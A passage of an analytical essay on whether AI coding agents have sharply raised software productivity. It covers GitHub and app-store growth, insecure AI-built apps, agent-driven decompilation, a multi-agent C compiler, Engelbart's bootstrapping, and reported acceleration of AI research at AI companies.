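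The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If models cause the growth, a company that adopts agents tomorrow gets most of the benefit at once. If practice causes it, each company has to spend most of a year learning to use them, as buyers of CASE tools expected.

Practice alone cannot keep doubling output. In the baseline estimates of He and colleagues, doubling accumulated AI code is associated with only about 3% more pull requests, and a tenfold increase with about 10% more. The early gains were large because developers started with almost no accumulated AI code. After a year of heavy use, a developer would need a better model or a different way of working to double output again.

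### Coding agents and Brooks's law

One argument for a sudden rise in productivity is that agents let a project add workers without the penalty in Brooks's law. Adding people makes a late project later for three main reasons. The people doing the work must take time to train the newcomers, the team has to divide the remaining work again, and communication grows faster than the team, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

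Suppose a late project has five developers and ten person-months of work left, so it will finish in two months. The manager adds five newcomers. For two months they contribute nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team completes only five person-months. Then all ten people work, but each loses a fifth of their time to coordination, and the remaining five person-months take about 0.6 months. The project finishes after about 2.6 months instead of two.

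Agents avoid much of this. They can read a repository in minutes without a colleague's help, and a manager can start ten of them today and stop them tomorrow. If agents wrote the remaining code in a few days and the five developers needed five person-months to check and integrate it, the project would finish in about one month, and the law would not have applied to the agents.

Whether agents avoid this problem depends on how much human attention each one needs. A new colleague learns the system once and then works more or less independently. An agent often starts a session with only the code and a few written instructions, which is why developers write files such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code to read at the start. A person has to supply any unwritten information each time, or the agent works without it. If checking the agents' work in the example took 12 person-months instead of five, the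 project would finish after 2.4 months, later than with no agents.

The evidence so far suggests that Brooks's law affects agents less in some projects than in others. Late projects are often large and old, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had its smallest effect in the oldest repositories. It also doubled the load on reviewers, who are like the experienced staff in Brooks's account because only people who know the system can judge whether a change belongs in it. A company short of reviewers can start more agents in a minute, but hiring and training more reviewers takes as long as it did before.

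## The surge in new code and apps since 2025

People are saving, submitting and publishing far more code than they did two years ago. GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, 2.7 times as many as in the year before. About twice as many new apps reached Apple's and Google's stores in the first half of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The company studies used data that ended by April 2026, so these totals might reflect a later jump in finished software that the studies missed. But GitHub counts commits in several incompatible ways, and some of the new apps may have no users.

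### GitHub's totals

GitHub publishes yearly figures in its Octoverse report. Under30CEO (2026) lists the totals from the October 2026 edition, which cover both public and private projects. A push sends one or more commits from a developer's computer to GitHub.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion | 2.7 times |
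| Pushes | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion | 2.7 times |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion | 2.4 times |

Growth was much faster by the end of the year. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Kumari, 2026, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*). Merged pull requests nearly quadrupled. More than a fifth of the year's commits came in that month. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, dates the start of the climb to January and the steepest part to about June. By then models had improved, and agents could work for days on remote computers.

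Commits grew by 29% between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, GitHub would have needed almost four years to reach 34.3 billion, so the 2026 total arrived nearly three years early. September's total arrived at least five years early. AI Impacts counts progress as a jump only if it arrives at least ten years early, and commits would have had to grow about 16-fold in a single year to meet that threshold.

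### Why GitHub once reported a billion commits

Many articles give a far smaller number of commits for 2025. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported 986 million, a thirteenth of the 12.9 billion in the newer report. Two differences in counting explain almost all of the gap.

The 2025 report covers only public projects unless it states otherwise. It gives an average of 82.19 million "commits" a month, or 986 million over twelve months, but these seem to be pushes. A later GitHub post, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, uses both words for the same figure. The newer report counts 6.7 billion pushes in all projects for 2025, so public projects made up about 15%. That is plausible, since the 2025 report put 81.5% of contributions in private projects. Each push carried 1.9 commits on average, so the 6.7 billion pushes contained about 12.7 billion commits.

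Mixing the counts makes growth look very large. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, compared "1 billion commits in 2025" with a current rate of 275 million a week, or 14 billion a year. Daring Fireball reported the comparison under the title *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026). Compared with the 12.9 billion in the full count, 14 billion would be an increase of less than 10%. Neither comparison is sound, because the weekly rate probably comes from a count different from both.

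GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, has used that other count. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) states that monthly commits grew from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. Even if every month from October to April had matched April's figure and every month from May to August had matched August's, adding September's 7.38 billion would bring the year's total to only 28.8 billion, well short of 34.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) nevertheless puts the April, August and September figures in one sequence, which makes commits appear to multiply 2.5 times between August and September.

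*Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, the number of commits that public projects sent and received, excluding automated activity. This number rose steadily, by about 19% a year, from 2019 to 2025. It broke from that trend afterward, at around the time Demirer and colleagues saw commits rise among Claude Code's early users.

### More commits for the same work

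Commits, or saved changes, have become a worse measure of work now that agents make so many of them. A programmer might commit a few times a day, while an agent can commit after each instruction. Several agents can also try the same job in separate copies of a project, most of which nobody will keep. In *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, Rickard recommends working this way.

One of Rickard's examples is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its makers used AI agents to rewrite it in the language Rust, at a rate of 695 commits an hour for two weeks. If the agents worked day and night, they made about 234,000 commits. The experts in METR's 2025 trial had averaged 1,500 commits each over five years, so about 156 of them would need five years to make that many. Rewriting Bun was a large job, but the number of commits mostly reflects how often agents save their work.

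The same problem affects GitHub's comparison of new projects. Those with a file of instructions for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026) points out that people working on projects without the file may use AI too, and that the difference does not prove productivity rose eightfold.

Merged pull requests are a better guide because a person or an automatic rule has accepted each change. They grew 2.4-fold over the year, while GitHub accounts grew by about a quarter, from 180 million to 225 million. Merged pull requests per account therefore nearly doubled. This is only a rough indicator of output per person because many accounts are inactive, and it is not adjusted for hours worked.

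Agents started 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September. The number started by agents rose about sixfold between those months, to 110 million. These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those probably contain AI-written code too, since GitHub can detect an agent only if it leaves a trace.

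Projects also accept a larger share of the agents' work. In February, projects merged 83% of pull requests with detected AI involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. By September, the rate had risen to 90% for pull requests with detected AI involvement and had not changed for the others. Agents may have improved, or reviewers may have become less strict. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the number grew.

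GitHub became a bottleneck. GitHub (2026) planned in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February was designing for thirtyfold. On 23 April a fault in the feature that merges waiting pull requests undid earlier changes in 658 projects. GitHub could not safely repair all of them, so customers had to restore the missing code by hand. On 17 August traffic reached a new peak, part of a data centre failed to keep up, and the service was down for almost eight hours. Growing demand explains only some of these failures. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, obtained figures from GitHub showing that its load had risen about 3.5 times in the two years to spring 2026, and noted that competitors presumably faced similar growth with fewer failures.

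### New apps, and who makes them

New app store listings are closer to finished software than new code on GitHub, because each one is a product that people can install. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports, using figures from the data company Sensor Tower, that the number of new iPhone and iPad apps barely changed for three years, then grew 24% in 2025. In December 2025 it was 60% higher than a year earlier. ITWeb (2026), citing The Atlantic and Sensor Tower, reports that Apple's and Google's stores together added nearly 1.3 million new apps from January to June 2026, or about 7,000 a day. That is double the number in the first half of either 2025 or 2024.

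The surge coincided with the spread of coding agents, though The Decoder cautions that the timing does not prove they caused it. The obvious explanation is "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app to an AI and accepts the code without reading much of it. People who have never programmed can publish apps this way.

Neither store records whether a publisher can program, so any estimate of the newcomers' share is indirect. If new apps rose from 100 to 200 a month, and existing publishers raised their output by 30%, the increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured, existing publishers would account for 130 of the 200 and newcomers for 70, or 35%. The share from people who could not program before is probably lower, because some newcomers are professional programmers who had never published an app, and because the 30% estimate predates the agents of mid-2026, which may have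 raised existing publishers' output further.

GitHub's figures also suggest that experienced users did much of the work. The accounts that pushed code in the past year had existed for 36 months on average, and over three-quarters of those that opened a pull request in August pushed again in September. But software is also spreading beyond the software industry. In a sample of public projects, those connected with mining and oil grew about 65-fold from 2022, and those in construction 17- to 18-fold. But the starting numbers may have been tiny, and mining companies employ programmers too.

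Store counts also leave out apps that people make only for themselves or their office. Like spreadsheets, these apps can save a great deal of time without appearing in any statistic, so newcomers may matter much more than store counts indicate.

### More apps without more use

To check whether anyone uses the extra apps, Demirer and colleagues recorded when each product first appeared and how many ratings or downloads it received. They covered Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older software download site.

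| Marketplace | New products since mid-2025 | Total use in the first three months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | Sharp acceleration | No increase |
| Chrome Web Store | Sharp acceleration | No increase |
| Google Play | Milder increase | No increase |
| SourceForge | Little change | No increase |

The researchers found that a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This counts against the idea that people were replacing general apps with ones that suited them better. A language teacher, for example, might drop a popular flashcard app for one that follows the class textbook. If many people did this, many new apps would have small but real audiences. That could be progress even if the number of new apps doubled while their total use stayed the same, leaving the average new app with half as many users.

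Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and say that their data cannot separate them. One is that the extra apps are poor, because when a tool makes publishing easier, people publish ideas that were not worth the effort before. They cite a similar finding by Reimers and Waldfogel that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

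The other explanation is that users need more than three months to find and adopt new software, and stores tend to recommend apps that already have ratings. People also concentrate their attention on a few apps. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini accounted for almost 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, although developers had released many others.

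Following the same apps for two or three years could settle the question. If discovery is slow, good apps from late 2025 should gain users well after launch, while poor ones would not. Better models might fix low quality, but they cannot give people more hours to try new apps. If limited time is the cause, more apps would mostly compete for the same users, and total use would stay flat even if the apps were good.

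The study leaves out an important category, software that companies build for their own staff, who don't have to discover it. An internal app with 20 users can be worth more than a public one with 2,000, so the lack of extra use in stores does not show that the new code is useless.

### Security flaws in AI-built apps

An app that nobody uses does little harm, but a popular one with a security flaw can expose its customers' data. According to ITWeb, *Understanding the (In)security of Vibe-Coded Applications* examined more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source applications and found at least one vulnerability in nine out of ten.

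That figure is less informative than it looks because a larger program, like a longer chain of spreadsheet formulas, is more likely to contain at least one mistake. Human programmers also leave flaws, so the useful comparison is with human-written applications of the same size.

The second study gave 12 coding agents 186 software tasks. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced working solutions for 57% of the tasks but solutions that were both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Adding security warnings to the instructions helped little. The study used tasks where human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, so the result exaggerates the danger in ordinary work. The model also dates from May 2025, and later ones are much more capable.

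Even so, the gap between 57% and 11.8% matters for newcomers. Someone who cannot read code can see whether an app works by trying it, but a missing check on who may open a customer's record has no visible effect until someone exploits it. The reassuring security results in *Not All Agents Are Equal* came from popular projects, where experienced maintainers choose what to accept, while a vibe-coded app may have no experienced person reviewing its code.

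Public apps are also riskier than most spreadsheets because they accept data from strangers, some of whom will try to break in. A faulty budget can mislead only the people who rely on it.

### Rebuilding games from their finished code

The largest gains in speed seem to come from rebuilding software that already exists. Publishers sell video games as machine instructions and usually keep the source code secret. Hobbyists have long rebuilt that source code by hand to repair old games, change them or run them on new machines. A volunteer team took almost two years to rebuild the source code of Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, finishing in November 2021.

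By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to reverse engineer video games, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product operates. On 15 October decomp.dev, a site that served these hobbyists, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Interest extends well beyond games. GitHub counted over 130,000 new public projects in 2026 that mention reverse engineering or interoperability, up from about 30,000 in 2025. Many of the 2026 projects may be unfinished.

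TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the success with games to the fact that a computer can check the result against the original. In the strictest form of the work, the loop runs like this:

1. Take the machine instructions for one function, a small part of the game that does one job.
2. Write source code that should produce those instructions.
3. Compile it with the same compiler and settings that the game's makers used.
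4. Compare the new instructions with the original ones.
5. If they differ, change the source code and try again. If they match, go on to the next function.

Nobody has to decide what the function should do or review the result to know that it behaves correctly. The agent can keep trying all night, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The check therefore removes the human step that limits output in the weak-link model.

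The check also lets an unreliable agent produce a reliable program. Suppose a game has 1,000 functions and an agent gets 95% of them right at the first attempt. About 50 are wrong, and without the check a person has to look through all 1,000 to find them. With it, the agent finds them in seconds and works only on those.

Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, used the same advantage. According to Rickard, it generated 77 million candidate programs for 770 submissions, or 100,000 for each. A computer can run that many programs on sample inputs and discard the failures, though no person could read them all.

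Even after a perfect match, the names and comments may need fixing. Compiling removes most of the original ones, so an agent has to invent replacements, and the check doesn't test whether they make sense. A function called `update_enemy` might control a door and still match exactly.

### Cloning office software

404 Media also reported on AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that mostly work. These clones copy what a program does without recovering its source code, so their makers can compare the two programs' behaviour but not their instructions. For a spreadsheet program, they might feed 10,000 formulas to both products and have an agent fix the clone wherever the answers differ.

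This check is looser because it covers only what somebody thought to test. A clone might pass all 10,000 formulas and still misplace a chart in a customer's annual report. Microsoft Office has accumulated features and file formats since the 1980s, and a firm with thousands of old documents is likely to depend on some of the obscure ones. A "mostly functional" clone may be good enough for a student writing an essay but useless to that firm. The description also doesn't cover support, security updates or the legal right to use the product, which is unclear because both the rebuilt games and the office clones are in a copyright grey area.

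A clone, like a faster version of an old program, adds little useful software. It mainly makes a product cheaper or lets people change it. Official statistics could even show a decline in software output, since they derive it from sales. If a free clone took a tenth of a publisher's customers, the publisher's measured output would fall even though people had lost nothing.

### Teams of agents

The best-documented case of many agents building one large program is a compiler for the language C. Rickard describes it as the work of 2,000 Claude Code sessions, which shared their changes through the version-control system Git. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that 16 agents worked for about two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could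 compile the core of the Linux operating system.

The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared project, so that the others would choose something else. It then worked in its own copy, merged its changes with the others' and took another task. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one.

Dividing the work among 16 agents broke down when the new compiler had to compile Linux, which was effectively one enormous test. All the agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs, so 16 were no better than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, a free compiler that programmers have used since the 1980s. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the files the new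 compiler had handled. Different agents could then work on different faults at the same time.

The first FORTRAN compiler took 18 person-years. The C compiler took at most two weeks of Carlini's time, less than 1/400 as much. The comparison is very unfair to IBM, because the FORTRAN group had to invent its methods, while the agents had decades of published compiler work in their training data and GCC to check against. Carlini's effort went mostly into the tests and scripts that kept the agents on course, which was the part that required judgement.

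The compiler was also worse than GCC. Its programs ran more slowly, even with GCC's optimisation switched off, and it still relied on GCC for one stage of starting an ordinary PC. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, when the codebase was about the size at which McKinney's agents had also begun to struggle.

A C compiler is close to an ideal job for a team of agents because it has a precise written standard, large collections of existing tests and a trusted existing compiler to compare it with. A new app for a dental practice has none of these. Its developer has to learn from the staff how they handle a cancelled appointment or a shared family account, and can only test the app by seeing whether the staff accept it.

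Old business systems fall between the two. A company could ask agents to replace a 30-year-old payroll program and compare the new version's results with several years of real payslips. That would catch most mistakes, but it could miss a rule for a rare kind of leave that nobody took in those years. The old program may also contain errors, and an agent told to match it exactly will copy them, so someone who understands payroll still has to decide whether each difference is an error in the new program or the old one.

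## Tools used to build better tools, from Engelbart to AI companies

The agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler can also work on the software that trains the next generation of agents, and AI companies already use them this way. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the gains compound, and productivity could rise tenfold without any one tool being ten times better than its predecessor. This is the strongest argument for a sudden rise. Douglas Engelbart built a laboratory around the same idea in the 1960s.

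### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for a study that SRI and the US Air Force jointly funded. A later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined the aim as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Artificial intelligence was popular at SRI, but Engelbart wanted computers to support human thinking, not replace it. One of his examples was an architect who designs a building on a screen while the computer does the clerical work. Another was a writing machine that lets an author move passages around without retyping the page.

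Engelbart proposed to help computer programmers first. They already worked with computers, and they often solved large, realistic problems alone. Any gain would also return to the laboratory, because its own staff had to write programs. He called this strategy bootstrapping, and it worked roughly like this:

1. Build tools for a small group of researchers.
2. Have them use the tools every day for their own work, including writing the next version.
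3. Notice what slows them down, and change the tools, the working methods and the training together.
4. Repeat with the improved tools.

Engelbart later described the method as evolving tools together with people's skills, knowledge and procedures. After his 1962 report, he received funding for a research centre at SRI, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*.

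By 1968 Engelbart's group had built a working system called NLS. Its users could edit text on a screen, jump between linked documents and share a screen with a colleague elsewhere. They pointed with a mouse, which he had invented, and could give commands with a five-key pad in the other hand. The group also wrote its own programming tools, including MOL940, a language for its computer, and Tree Meta, a program for making compilers.

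In December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration lasted 90 minutes, according to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, and later became known as the Mother of All Demos. It introduced most of the audience to the mouse, linked text and video conferencing.

The laboratory didn't keep its lead. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Several members went to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which developed the windows and mouse that Apple and Microsoft later brought to the public. NLS also took a long time to learn. Typing on its five-key pad, for example, meant memorising a combination of keys for each letter, and the pad never became popular.

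### Why a head start was not enough

The economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart's story in a 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells a few patents but keeps its main improvements to itself. Its developers use each version to build a better one, until the company can undercut almost every other industry. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Loops of tools that improve other tools are common, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such loops in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

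Engelbart came closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood in 1962 that computer tools could improve one another unusually fast, and he knew in detail what they would look like. He led a skilled team for years, but it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

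The earlier cases support Hanson on this point. IBM needed error reports from many sites to make the first FORTRAN compiler reliable, and spreadsheet users found applications that the makers hadn't planned. To be useful, a text editor also needs undo commands, printer support and a file format that colleagues can open, and its first developers discover many of these needs only when other people start using it.

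Still, this is one case, and the team ran out of money as well as ideas, so a better-funded laboratory might have gone further. The loop also arguably succeeded outside the laboratory, since engineers now use computers to design faster computers. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse spread worldwide, but pointed out that it did so gradually, as part of ordinary economic growth.

### Yudkowsky's reply

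In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart failed for a different reason. In his view, the tools helped people type and arrange their ideas but did not help people think of them.

He compared the tools to a compiler that speeds up other programs. If its makers run it on its own code, it might become 50% faster. The faster compiler makes the same improvements as the old one, only sooner, so running it on its own code again gains nothing.

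Yudkowsky considered the possibility that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into fighting the typewriter. An expected gain of 20% would then be 2%. If a 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then 1%, productivity rises by a factor of only 1.67 in total, too little to overtake an outside world with a thousand times as many people. He also described the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, a feature of a couple of hundred lines of code that took more than a year to produce, with an unimpressive result. Better editing tools would not have settled the arguments among the 43 people at Microsoft who had a say in it.

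Hanson doubted this in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion, Magic*. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to minds should count as recursive, when every important invention widens the range of things people can improve next.

AI changes Yudkowsky's premise more than Hanson's. A coding agent does some of the design work itself, so a better agent can contribute more to the next one, which a mouse could not. Agents also supply some of the small insights that Engelbart's team lacked the people to find. One Anthropic researcher, quoted in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, said that promising directions come from the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process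 in which AI speeds up its own development.)

But as with the rebuilt games, this works only where a computer can score the results. Insights into what people want from a program still require Hanson's large community of users.

AI companies also resemble UberTool only in part. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that only its own staff could use. But it sells its earlier models to everyone, including programmers at rival companies, and depends on chips that other firms make.

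### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether such a loop accelerates depends on two numbers. Suppose a team has just made its tools twice as good. Let s be the factor by which this speeds up the team's work, and h the factor by which the next doubling takes more work than the last, because the team has already made the easiest improvements. If the last doubling took a time T₁, the next takes

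T₂ = T₁ × h / s

If s is larger than h, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, progress is steady, and if h is larger, progress slows. In each row of the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Share of the team's work that the tools speed up | Extra work for each doubling (h) | 2nd doubling, months | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.5 times | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
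| All of it | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All of it | 3 times | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Half of it | 1.5 times | 13.5 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 32.3 |

In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would limit growth before then.

The last row has the same h as the first but applies Amdahl's law. The first doubling of the tools makes the team 1.33 times as fast. The second adds a factor of only 1.2 and the third 1.11, because the half of the work that the tools don't speed up takes a growing share of the time. After five doublings the tools are 32 times as good, but the team is only 1.94 times as fast. Engelbart's laboratory was probably in this position, with tools that sped up much less than half of its work.

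Software as a whole has been in a loop of this kind since the 1950s, because programmers write the editors, compilers and debuggers that other programmers use. In project databases, productivity has grown only 2 to 3% a year, even though the number of people making such tools has grown enormously. Among human programmers, then, h seems to have been at least as large as s.

Brooks's threshold is easier to reach than the runaway case. A tenfold rise in a decade is 3.3 doublings, so a team would meet it by doubling its speed every three years. It could do so even if each doubling took longer than the last, as long as the first ones were quick.

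### What AI companies report about themselves

At first, the companies published the share of their code that AI wrote. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. These shares are weak evidence about s, because writing code is only part of the job.

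OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how its own researchers use agents, gives more informative figures. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from the update with others from it that were reported in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

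| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

The agents still struggled with research judgement, experiment planning and software quality, and people often had to correct work that appeared complete. OpenAI did not treat the figures as proof that its science was advancing faster.

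The company's researchers still rely heavily on agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that the agents make the team about 1.67 times as productive. The true figure is probably lower, because a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output.

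### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most important measurement of a loop in progress. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

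Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. According to Rodriguez, METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

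One piece of evidence for that figure is that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Another is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that most of the gain still came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

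Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access, unlike a bank examiner's, depends on the company's goodwill.

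There are other explanations for the published numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for that, he put the acceleration at about 1.4 times. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so some of it may be catching up with them. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge METR's result using public data but ended up convinced by it.

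Even a doubling is much smaller than the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. If both numbers were right, Amdahl's law would imply that the work AI sped up accounts for only about 55% of what drives progress. The polls are too weak for this to be more than an illustration.

Doubling the rate of progress on an index also doesn't mean doubling the useful software produced per hour, because the index measures how well models do on scored tests. A company could improve its models faster by using more computing power for experiments or by hiring, and neither would raise productivity as measured here.

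### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, METR estimates that length for a set of software tasks, has the model attempt them all, and fits a curve to the results. Success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people.

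The horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

If that continued, a public model would have an even chance of completing a month of software work (about 167 hours) by September 2027, and a year of software work (2,000 hours) about a year later. At the older pace, a model would reach the one-year mark in mid-2030.

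These estimates have wide margins. In January, METR (2026) explained that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. For one leading model, the top of the likely range was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the tasks are neat and easy to check, unlike most software work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024 but warned that it might not extend to work that is hard to check for correctness.

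A long horizon also saves less time than its length suggests. Suppose a developer gives an agent a 27-hour task, spends four hours on instructions and checking, and has to do the job by hand when the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the job takes an average of 17.5 hours of human work, a gain of about 1.5 times. A tenfold gain requires much higher reliability and less checking. With 95% success and one hour of instructions and checking, the average falls to 2.35 hours, a gain of about 11 times.

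Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks now exaggerate what agents can do inside companies. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer. One reason is that METR bases its task lengths on skilled programmers who are not experts in the particular field, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast.

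A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current pace, so by itself it would delay the forecasts without refuting them. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because task lengths at OpenAI grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted. But OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, so progress on real work is also fast, though perhaps not tenfold a year.

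### Computing power and judgement

AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a team spends two days preparing each experiment, which then takes three days to run. If agents make the preparation ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 5 days to 3.2, making it 1.56 times as fast. If the agents also halve the running time, the cycle becomes 2.9 times as fast. Compute therefore still limits the speedup, but less than it seems to, because agents can also shorten the runs.

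Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research overall, and more research produces better AI. The first two determine s in the formula above, and the last determines h. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that the first stage was much stronger than expected. A doubling of speed that came mainly from labour also rules out the strictest view of the second stage, in which progress can go no faster than compute grows. Compute could still become the bottleneck later, and some new methods might appear only when companies train larger models. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but wasn't confident, because its assessment had changed several times as it learned more.

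Davidson argues that the evidence strongly suggests AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but that it is weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

The other limit is judgement. METR's November tests included some open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but that the models' clearest successes were on coding and optimisation, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people who were tested.

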